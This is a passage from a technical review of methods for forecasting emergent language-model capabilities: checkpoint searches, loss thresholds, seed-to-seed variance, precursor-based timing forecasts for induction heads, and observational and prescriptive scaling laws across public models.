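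4. Repeat until a failing checkpoint stands next to a passing one, and take the midpoint between them as the estimated time.

This search needs at most 9 evaluations per run, or 450 for 50 runs. But it can miss a skill that a model gains and later loses. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how strongly Pythia's 70-million-parameter model used a mechanism for continuing repeated text. The score reached 0.93 early in training but had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. With a pass mark of 0.5, a search that ended at 67 billion tokens would record that the model never had the ability. Testing a few widely spaced checkpoints first would guard against this.

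The score at which a skill counts as learned also affects the result. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which different models acquired skills. Across 36 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.86 when the threshold was a fixed score of 0.5, but 0.53 when it was half of each model's own best score. Under the second rule, a model whose best score is 10% counts as having learned the skill at 5%. Howe abandoned a similar rule after one unusually high score late in training distorted it.

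### Plotting scores against loss

Step numbers are a poor way to compare models of different sizes, because larger models learn more from the same number of tokens. Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

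On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models' scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then rose gradually. Plotted against loss, the scores for the three model sizes lay on the same curve, although Xu and colleagues later found exceptions on C-Eval and GSM8K.

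Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have. If $\eta$ is the threshold and guessing counts as zero, the score is

$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss $L$ falls. When all models train on the same amount of data, the loss law turns this into a threshold in model size:

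$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. With $\alpha = 0.34$, a 10% error in $\eta - L_\infty$ changes the predicted size by about a third.

A developer who has seen the threshold in one model can use it to predict when another model trained on the same data will begin to improve. The threshold doesn't help predict a new capability, because all models with a loss above it score the same. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this corpus and tokenizer, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for the rise comes from three runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, but none scored clearly above guessing on the four tests.

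Du and colleagues think difficulty is a more likely explanation for the shared threshold than answer format. GSM8K requires a written answer instead of a letter, and scores on RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start. Format might still explain part of the threshold, because Bhagia and colleagues saw scores on all their lettered multiple-choice tests rise together, presumably when the models learned to answer with a letter.

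#### Scoring only the correct option

The threshold is also evidence against the argument that jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with either the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score, and the threshold remained. They didn't report a continuous metric for GSM8K, where exact-match scoring could miss early progress.

In 2023, Xia and colleagues scored BIG-Bench tasks by the perplexity of the correct option alone and found smooth improvement on almost all of them. Du and colleagues object to this continuous metric in particular because it ignores the wrong options. In Xia and colleagues' own results, the wrong options also became more likely, and the gap between them and the correct options widened only near the end of training.

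A model's Brier score can also improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each letter 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 show ability. Du and colleagues compared models with this baseline on the four tasks where Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had made jumps disappear, and found that only the largest model beat guessing. For this comparison, they had to assume that the published scores had been divided by the number of options.

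### When seeds fall into two groups

Du and colleagues trained each of their three large models once, as almost everyone does at that scale. With one run per size, we can't tell whether a jump came from scale or luck.

Suppose that every run either learns a skill and scores 90%, or fails to learn it and scores zero. Larger models are more likely to learn it:

| Model size | Share of runs that learn the skill | Average score over many seeds | One possible set of single runs |
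|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% |

The average rises gradually, though no single run scores 45%. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 72% chance of getting a chart with a single clean jump from 0% to 90%. The jump appears at size 3 in 29% of cases, at size 4 in another 29%, and at sizes 2 and 5 in about 7% each. In another 27% of cases, the score rises and then falls back to zero at a larger size.

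In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that many reported jumps arise this way. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in seed.

At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose more gradually. Zhao and colleagues could choose seeds that produced a scaling curve with a sudden jump or one that was nearly a straight line.

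The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the hardest token in each answer. So all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the split.

There was still a real threshold, because the successful group appeared abruptly when models reached three layers in one series, or two attention heads per layer in another (an attention head is a unit that lets the model draw information from earlier tokens). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. This threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a forecaster with enough seeds would have seen some successes before the apparent jump.

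In a second task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy fell and then rose as models became wider. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A forecaster who tracked only the average would have mistaken the drop for a decline in ability.

#### Evidence from language

Training hundreds of large language models was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to random values. They then trained each model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different resets per mixture in the main experiments.

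When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10% MMLU, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. At higher proportions, nearly all scored at least 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all reached that score with 10% MMLU. The models' losses on MMLU answers also fell into separate groups, while the distribution of their ordinary training losses had a single peak.

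These runs started from the same pretrained weights in all the other layers, so they probably understate how much independent runs would differ. The split also mostly reflected whether a model had relearned the answer format, a narrower skill than answering the questions.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule depends on sentence structure, but a simpler rule based on word order also fits the training examples. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences, but some learned the simpler one and scored zero. Even the average across seeds jumped, from near zero to about 80%, when a tenth of the accompanying sentences had a structure that favoured the correct rule. Averaging over seeds smooths a curve only if the chance of success changes gradually.

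Scores on ordinary benchmarks vary much less between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing both the initial weights and the order of the text. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss had spiked. But the models often gave different answers to the same questions. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with similar average accuracy on a broad benchmark can therefore differ a lot in what they have learned.

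#### How many seeds a forecaster needs

If 5% of small models learn a skill, ten training runs have only a 40% chance of including a success. A forecaster would need 59 runs for a 95% chance. Even when ten out of ten runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%.

Zhao and colleagues recommend separately forecasting the probability that a run learns the skill and the score of runs that learn it. If a developer will train only one large model and the forecast probability is 80%, even a perfect forecast leaves a one-in-five chance that the model won't have the skill.

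### Sudden changes in attention

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues used the additional Pythia runs to look for the same randomness in the timing of jumps. They tested ten seeds at each of the five sizes, using the binary search described above. Success meant that the correct next token was the model's most likely output.

In the main task, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned this, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it sooner on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low until the model succeeded, then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints.

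The researchers found similar rises on three other tasks: repeating a word split into two tokens, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence. In "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary".

#### Patching the earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. At each position in the text, an attention head spreads its weight over the earlier tokens, and this spread is its attention pattern. The experiment had four steps:

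1. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but force one head to use its later pattern.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct token rises, and repeat for every head.
4. Force the 16 heads with the largest effects to use their later patterns together.

With these patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the improvement in the probability of the correct token. Its other weights were unchanged, so it already had most of what it needed to use the information once attention pointed to the right tokens. Hu and colleagues had suggested that new circuits might explain accelerating scores but hadn't looked inside their models. This experiment provides the kind of internal evidence they lacked, but for jumps during training rather than across model sizes.

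The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, so the result may exaggerate how well those heads explain the skill in general. On other copying prompts, the sets of important heads overlapped about five times as much as random sets would, but most heads still differed. The timing also varied between prompts, so the average over a large test of copying would rise more gradually.

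#### Why attention might change abruptly

Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, the input was a row of 16 random bits, and each output bit recorded whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model learned which three input bits determined another output bit.

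Partial progress on this task barely improves a model's predictions. A model that attends to only two of the three bits still can't predict the output better than a coin toss, because the third bit determines whether the total is odd or even. Adding a bias that pushed attention towards the right bits removed the long flat stretches.

Longer inputs made learning much harder. In another task, each new cell depended only on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Models with rows of 512 cells made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the attention bias they learned the task in under 1,000. A flat score can therefore mean that the model has not yet learned which inputs to use, even when the rest of the computation is easy. Some natural skills may offer more reward for partial progress, and those should improve more gradually.

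### Did log-probability rise first?

Baherwani and colleagues plotted only probability, and on such a chart any early gains at very low probabilities would be invisible.

Howe measured a related skill on a logarithmic scale, as the improvement in a model's log-probability for a random sequence when the sequence appeared a second time. In Pythia models, the improvement was 0.022 at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), so repetition made each token about 2% more likely. At the next checkpoint tested, the improvement was 9.7, so repetition made each token about 16,000 times more likely. Any early rise would have had to happen between those two checkpoints.

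Howe also trained small models and tested them at much shorter intervals. In these runs, the log-probability did begin to rise gradually before the jump. This early rise was a sign that something was changing, but it had almost no correlation across runs with when the jump came (−0.03), so it couldn't be used to predict when the skill would appear.

These results fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the loss on a single token often drops in one short stretch. They don't settle the question for Baherwani and colleagues' tasks. Many models learned those tasks later in training, where Pythia's checkpoints are relatively close together. Anyone could check this by plotting the log-probabilities from the same 50 runs, without training a new model.

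### Forecasting the moment in a single run

Howe watched each run for an internal change that comes before the jump in ability, and used it to try to forecast when the jump would happen. Howe had to state the predicted time in advance, and also counted false alarms on runs that never gained the ability.

#### What the grokking runs showed

The first tests used 466 runs of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. Howe's networks learned either to do modular arithmetic or to read handwritten digits. In the jumps that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the model instead improves on its training text and gains the skill at the same time.

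On the handwritten digits, the best forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the network generalised. But it relied partly on the overall size of the network's weights. When Howe changed the training method so that weight size no longer tracked progress, the median warning fell to zero.

On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster kept false alarms below 5%. Some runs that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jump. A warning sign that also appears in most failed runs is useless for predicting a jump, even if it appears before every one.

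#### A warning sign for induction heads

The language-model experiments used a separate set of 118 runs to forecast the formation of induction heads. An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If "tion" followed "atten" earlier in a text, then when "atten" appears again, the head finds the earlier "tion" and makes it more likely as the next token.

To do this, the model first needs a previous-token head, which attaches to each token a record of the one before it. The induction head finds the right place because the record at the earlier "tion" is "atten". Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as the warning sign, or precursor.

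Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the seed. The models learned to use the repetition at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Those whose precursors appeared earlier also tended to gain the skill earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The precursors gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the time the runs took to learn the skill.

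A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Judging a forecast therefore requires knowing its warning time as well as its correlation.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast window from 825 to 1,125 steps after the precursor. The jump fell inside the window in all of the other 15. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new kinds of runs. These blind tests used settings that hadn't influenced the rule:

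| Test | What changed | Jumps inside the window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Nothing except the seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The runs in the last column couldn't learn the skill because Howe had removed all repetition from their training text or used a model with only one layer.

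#### Where the rule broke

Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful even without repetition. The precursor now appeared in all ten runs that couldn't learn induction, so the original rule gave ten false alarms. These all disappeared when the rule also required an early rise in the copying score at the same time as the precursor. In the ten runs that could learn induction, the combined signal gave a median warning of 1,900 steps and correctly predicted the order in which the runs learned it.

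The fixed window also failed when training ran at a different speed. Halving the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text used per step) made the gap between precursor and skill more than twice as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the ratio was more stable than the gap:

$$t_{\text{skill}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{precursor}}$$

A third blind test used a new learning rate and a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's time. All five jumps fell inside the window.

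But the proportional window is much less precise. For a precursor at step 5,400, the fixed rule forecasts a jump between steps 6,225 and 6,525, while the proportional rule forecasts one between steps 5,994 and 7,344. The second window is 1,350 steps wide, which is most of the 1,750-step range within which all 30 original runs learned the skill. The proportional rule does adjust to changes in training speed, so it is better suited to a new training setup than to distinguishing seeds within an old one.

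The preregistration also offers less protection than usual, because Howe recorded the predictions in a personal public repository rather than an independent registry. Each prediction in the repository is dated before the corresponding data, but no other group has repeated the experiments yet.

### From small models to large ones

The precursor also appeared before the skill in published checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo models. At 1 billion tokens, an OLMo 2 model had formed the precursor but couldn't copy. It could copy at the next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens. These results support the same order of events in larger models but give only a rough estimate of the time between the two.

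Howe concludes that public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual seeds, because the Pythia models examined had one run per configuration and all formed induction heads at the same checkpoint. The ten-seed runs provide more runs per configuration, but their checkpoints are still too far apart. In Howe's small models, the slowest seed took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Pythia's checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000, a factor of 1.95, so variation of that size could easily fit between them. Baherwani and colleagues' copying task would be a better test because runs learned it at widely different times, but someone would first have to find a precursor for it.

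The main obstacle to using the method on advanced capabilities is knowing what must form first. Researchers know this for induction heads because they understand how those work, but nobody has a comparable account of most skills that developers want to forecast, such as finding security flaws in software. Baherwani and colleagues also warn that their results come from elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

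False-alarm rates would be hard to establish as well. Howe's combined signal produced no false alarms in 33 runs that couldn't learn the skill, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. A developer of a very large model can't afford even a few such runs at full size.

Small models could still supply many of the seeds. Sixty runs at a thousandth of the target's compute would use 6% of that compute in total and give a good chance of seeing a skill that only one small run in twenty learns. The forecaster would then have to extrapolate the success rate across a thousandfold increase in compute. Studies of seeds so far have measured success rates but have not tested a forecast over that range.

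## Observational scaling laws across public models

A forecaster who can't afford to train a series of models can test public ones instead. Developers have released hundreds, which together cover the range of scale far more densely than any single family. But training compute alone doesn't reliably order them by capability. Meta used $7.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train OPT-66B and $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ to train Llama 2 7B, yet OPT-66B scores 27% on MMLU, barely above chance, while Llama 2 7B scores 44%.

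Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predict performance from measured ability instead of compute. They assume that a few underlying abilities determine a model's score on any task, that this relationship is the same for every model family, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. If this is right, one formula can cover models from many developers.

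### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on standard benchmarks.
2. Reduce each model's scores to a few numbers, its principal capabilities.
3. Check that these numbers rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family.
4. Fit a sigmoid that predicts the target score from the principal capabilities.
5. Convert each prediction into the compute that one reference family would need to do equally well.

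The second step uses principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If $B_m$ lists the scores of model $m$ and $\gamma$ contains the weights, the principal capabilities are

$$S_m = \gamma B_m$$

The third step tests whether, for each family $f$,

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

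where $C_m$ is training compute and $\theta_f$ measures how much the family gains from each tenfold increase. The fourth step fits the target accuracy $Y_m$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$Y_m \approx (1-h) + h\,\sigma(P_m), \qquad P_m = \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $h$ allows for a score floor above zero (in most of the experiments $h$ is 1, so the floor is zero). All families share the constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$, so these have no subscript $f$.

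Within one family, $P_m$ should also follow a straight line against log-compute, with slope $w_f$ and intercept $b_f$. Solving for compute gives the last step:

$$\log \bar{C}_{m,f} = \frac{P_m - b_f}{w_f}$$

$\bar{C}_{m,f}$ is the equivalent compute, the amount that family $f$ would need to match model $m$ on the target task. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference family.

### A worked example

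For two-digit multiplication, the published formula comes to

$$P = 1.62\,\text{MMLU} + 1.95\,\text{ARC} + 0.55\,\text{HellaSwag} - 0.63\,\text{Winogrande} + 0.14\,\text{TruthfulQA} + 6.80\,\text{XWinograd} + 6.52\,\text{HumanEval} - 8.00$$

with every score written as a fraction. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and XWinograd is a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to. Llama 2 7B's seven scores, in the same order, are 0.44, 0.53, 0.78, 0.74, 0.39, 0.75 and 0.13. They give $P = -0.27$, and the sigmoid turns this into a predicted accuracy of 43%.

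For the Llama 2 family, $P = 2.22\log_{10}\bar{C} - 4.45$, with compute in units of $10^{21}$ operations. Setting $P$ to −0.27 gives an equivalent compute of $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, close to the $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ that Meta really used. The same calculation for three other models gives:

| Model | Actual compute | Predicted accuracy | Llama 2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | $7.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 10% | $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ |
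| Llama 2 7B | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 43% | $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Phi-2 | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 72% | $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Qwen1.5-7B | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 82% | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ |

OPT-66B performs like a Llama 2 model with about a seventh of its compute. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, performs like one with 12 times its compute, though Phi-2's total excludes the compute used to generate some of its training text with other models.

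A model's equivalent compute depends on the task. The formula for GSM8K with written-out reasoning equates Phi-2 with a Llama 2 model trained with $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, almost five times the figure for multiplication.

### What the principal capabilities measure

Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight benchmarks for each of 77 base models (models that have had only pretraining) from 21 families. The first principal component of these scores explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%.

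The first component gives positive weight to all eight benchmarks, most of all to GSM8K and MMLU, and the researchers call it general capability. The second, which they call reasoning, increases with higher scores in mathematics and code and decreases with higher scores on commonsense tests such as HellaSwag. The third puts most of its weight on HumanEval, so they call it programming.

These names may overstate what the components measure. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the leading component is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the components fit the chosen benchmarks too closely to generalise well to others. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences abilities and each benchmark measures those abilities with some error, and reports that it predicted results on unseen benchmarks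 more accurately. For forecasting, the poor generalisation is the more serious problem, since a stand-in for size can still predict scores.

A straight line fit the first component well in the twelve families that Ruan and colleagues charted, with $R^2$ of at least 0.94. But some families have only three models, and a line with two adjustable constants often fits three points well. The slopes also ranged from 0.13 for OPT to 0.58 for CodeLlama. The six shallowest slopes belong to families whose models mostly used fewer than $10^{23}$ operations, so part of the difference may come from benchmarks that barely register progress in small models rather than from efficiency.

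### Forecasting four emergent tasks

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. They split the models at Llama 2 7B's compute, with 47 for fitting and 30 for testing. They used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For comparison, they fitted a sigmoid to training compute alone.

The table converts their mean squared errors on the test models into typical errors by taking the square root.

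| Task | Typical error, compute only | Typical error, observational law |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

The observational law was clearly better on all four tasks. An error of 10 points is large if you need an exact score, but small enough to distinguish a model that can multiply from one that can't.

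The method can also work with fairly few models. In a separate test on GSM8K, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while randomly chosen sets did much worse.

#### Predictions recorded in advance

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. They consider the forecasts for the emergent tasks accurate, although their charts don't show a separate error for the new models. They call the forecasts for GSM8K "a bit off" when models answer without written reasoning.

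This check guards against formulas that fit only the models available at the time. But the forecasts still used the new models' benchmark scores, so nobody could have made the forecasts before those models existed.

#### Agents and reasoning prompts

The same approach can cover models whose developers keep training compute secret. Ruan and colleagues applied it to AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. They held out GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. All the models used for fitting scored at least 10 points lower than the held-out models.

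The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas, which makes sense because agent tasks often involve code or commands. However, one or two test models are very little evidence. When the researchers held out the top fifth of models on AgentBench instead of the top tenth, the formula underestimated the strongest ones.

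They also forecast how much models gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wei and colleagues had listed this gain as appearing only at scale. On GSM8K, the fitted curves give a gain of about 12 points for a Llama 2 model trained with $10^{23}$ operations and 46 points for one trained with $10^{24}$. The gain grows quickly but without a sudden threshold.

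### Why more models turn a step into a curve

The fitted curve for unscrambling words has a slope of 2.00 for each tenfold increase in equivalent compute, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes roughly a 160-fold increase. For three-digit subtraction, the slope is 5.50 and the same rise takes only a sixfold increase.

GPT-3's two largest models differ in compute by a factor of 13. A family with that gap could go from below 10% to above 90% on subtraction with no model in between, so its chart would show a sudden jump regardless of the curve's true shape. Public models from many families are spread across the compute range, so several are likely to fall where accuracy is rising.

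These charts are smooth partly by construction. Their horizontal axis, equivalent compute, is a rescaled version of $P$, and the fitting procedure chose the weights in $P$ to bring the points close to a sigmoid. The curve's accuracy on held-out models is therefore better evidence than its smoothness.

Most public models also come from a single run, so some of the scatter around the curve may reflect differences between seeds.

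### Some models must already score above chance

Adding models doesn't help if they all score at the floor, where very different sigmoids fit the same scores. Here are two curves that agree at $10^{22}$ operations. The first is the fitted curve for unscrambling words, and the second is an invented one with half the slope:

| Equivalent compute | Slope 2.00 | Slope 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 0.2% | 0.6% |
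| $10^{22}$ | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| $10^{24}$ | 47% | 11% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, a model at $10^{21}$ would get about two right under the first curve and six under the second. Chance could easily hide that difference, yet the two curves' forecasts at $10^{24}$ are 36 points apart.

Ruan and colleagues' results show the same problem. The confidence interval was wide for questions in Persian, where few of the weaker models beat chance. When they tested harder benchmarks, they left out two on which open models made little progress and raised the dividing line so that more models in the fit would have useful scores.

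#### Where the forecasts started

For the arithmetic tasks, the original dividing line made the test trivial because many of the 47 weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered it to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute and removed GSM8K from the input benchmarks. Both changes made the test harder, and the results in the error table reflect them.

Even so, the jump had begun below the new line. The fitted curves give the following scores for a Llama 2 model with exactly the compute of the dividing line:

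| Task | Dividing line | Fitted score there |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 9% |
| Questions in Persian | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 16% |
| Two-digit multiplication | $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 18% |

Ruan and colleagues write that they can often forecast a jump from models "only slightly above random". This is fair for Persian but generous for arithmetic, where models at the dividing line had already improved substantially. A forecaster also wouldn't know where to put the line for a new task, because that depends on where the jump occurs.

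Dividing models by compute also leaves the two groups overlapping in ability. For the non-arithmetic tasks, Phi-2, which scored 58% on MMLU, was in the lower-compute group, while the largest BLOOM model, which scored 31%, was in the higher-compute group. The researchers therefore repeated the test with models divided by their accuracy on the target task. Across both types of split and a range of cutoffs, the observational law had a much lower overall error than laws based on compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons.

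### What the input benchmarks give away

An observational forecast is easy if an input benchmark tests nearly the same thing as the target, so Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from the inputs when forecasting arithmetic. They also avoided MMLU-Pro as a target because MMLU was an input. They kept HumanEval as an input for the agent tasks, which is reasonable if the aim is to save the cost of running agents, but it makes the result less surprising.

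The forecast can fail if the benchmarks used to make it don't cover the skill being predicted. On a task where models convert text into phonetic symbols, the predicted curve didn't match the stronger models' scores. The researchers suggest that their benchmarks may have missed the ability the task requires.

The fitted weights also suggest that some forecasts rely on coincidence. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far is 34.27, on XWinograd, which tests the understanding of pronouns in several languages. A rise of one percentage point in a model's XWinograd score can raise its predicted subtraction accuracy from 50% to 58%. Understanding pronouns is unlikely to cause skill at subtraction. The two probably just happened to improve together among the small models used for the fit, and they may not do so in models trained on a different mix of text.

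Contamination, where benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, can also break the relation. A leaked input benchmark makes the model look more capable than it is, so the formula predicts a target score that is too high. If the target has leaked too, the forecast may look accurate even though the model has memorised both. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for contamination.

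### Forecasting from a training plan

A developer deciding whether to train a larger model has no benchmark scores for it. The developer can still use an observational law, but must first predict the model's principal capabilities from the planned compute, using a line fitted to earlier models in the same family. This prediction has the same difficulties as other forecasts within one family, including the small number of models.

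As in two-stage forecasts, errors in the first step matter most during a jump. Suppose the developer's estimate of equivalent compute puts the model at the midpoint of the curve, but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The predicted accuracy for two-digit multiplication then ranges from 34% to 66%. For three-digit subtraction, which has a steeper curve, it ranges from 16% to 84%.

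Ruan and colleagues accept that their method mainly suits questions about existing models, such as how much a new prompting technique will help, and doesn't carry over directly to planning a pretraining run. When they forecast from compute within a single model family, they usually needed at least five models. Tests with Qwen1.5 and OPT each worked on one task and failed on another.

### Predicting the best attainable score

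Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask how high a score a developer with a given pretraining budget can get from a model after post-training, the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems. They call this prescriptive scaling. They use about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, for models released between 2022 and early 2026.

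They fit a curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute instead of through the middle. If $z$ is the logarithm of pretraining compute, the curve is

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + bz)$$

and about 98% of models with that compute should score below it. To fit such a curve, the researchers use a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. If $r$ is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty is

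$$\rho(r) = \max(0.98\,r,\; -0.02\,r)$$

A model 10 points above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much to the loss as one 10 points below, which pushes the curve towards the highest scores. The researchers used a slightly smoothed version of this loss.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the single best score because it may come from an unusual model. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. They didn't investigate the cause, but they note that such isolated high scores can come from leaked questions or training aimed at one benchmark.

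#### Which limits stayed put

To test whether these limits hold over time, they divided models on a public leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The table gives the estimated limit for a pretraining budget of $10^{24}$ operations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Change between periods |
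|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some, mostly early |
| BBH | Hard BIG-Bench tasks | 70% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional knowledge | 56% | Little |
| MATH, level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 54% | Clear rise |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |

The researchers use "little" to mean that the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a 2-point error could mean that 4% of models were above the curve, or none, instead of the intended 2%.

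Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share was off by 2.2 points on newer models. A flat line fitted without compute was off by 3.6, so compute improved the forecast, but not by much. The test covered only the range of compute that appeared in both periods, so it shows whether a limit lasts into the next few months but not whether the curve holds for models larger than any in the fit.

#### A jump that came with time

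Attainable scores rose most on hard mathematics. In a separate fit to model size and release date, the estimated attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast that extrapolated from the early models by size alone would have missed most of the progress in mathematics.

The limits fitted to the leaderboard mostly still held for newer models released up to March 2026. The exceptions were mainly on MATH, where the limit had risen mostly among models with a lot of compute.

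Zhang and colleagues also looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. They compared models released before and after the problems became public, controlling for each model's score on an older mathematics test. The later models did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.15$). The comparison can't rule out a small effect, and it wouldn't detect leaks that raised scores on both tests.

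#### One component that follows compute

When they reduced their six benchmarks to principal components, the first three explained about 95% of the variation, much as in the earlier study. But only the first component's upper limit clearly rose with compute, while the limits of the second and third were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues had found that all three generally rose with compute within model families, though the second and third did so less regularly.

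The two studies used different benchmarks, and one looked within model families while the other pooled them, so the results don't directly conflict. But they suggest caution about forecasts from a training plan. The formula for three-digit subtraction gives a weight of 39.55 to the third component and 5.98 to the first. If the third component doesn't reliably follow compute, a developer can't predict that part of the score from a compute budget.

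### Models trained with reinforcement learning

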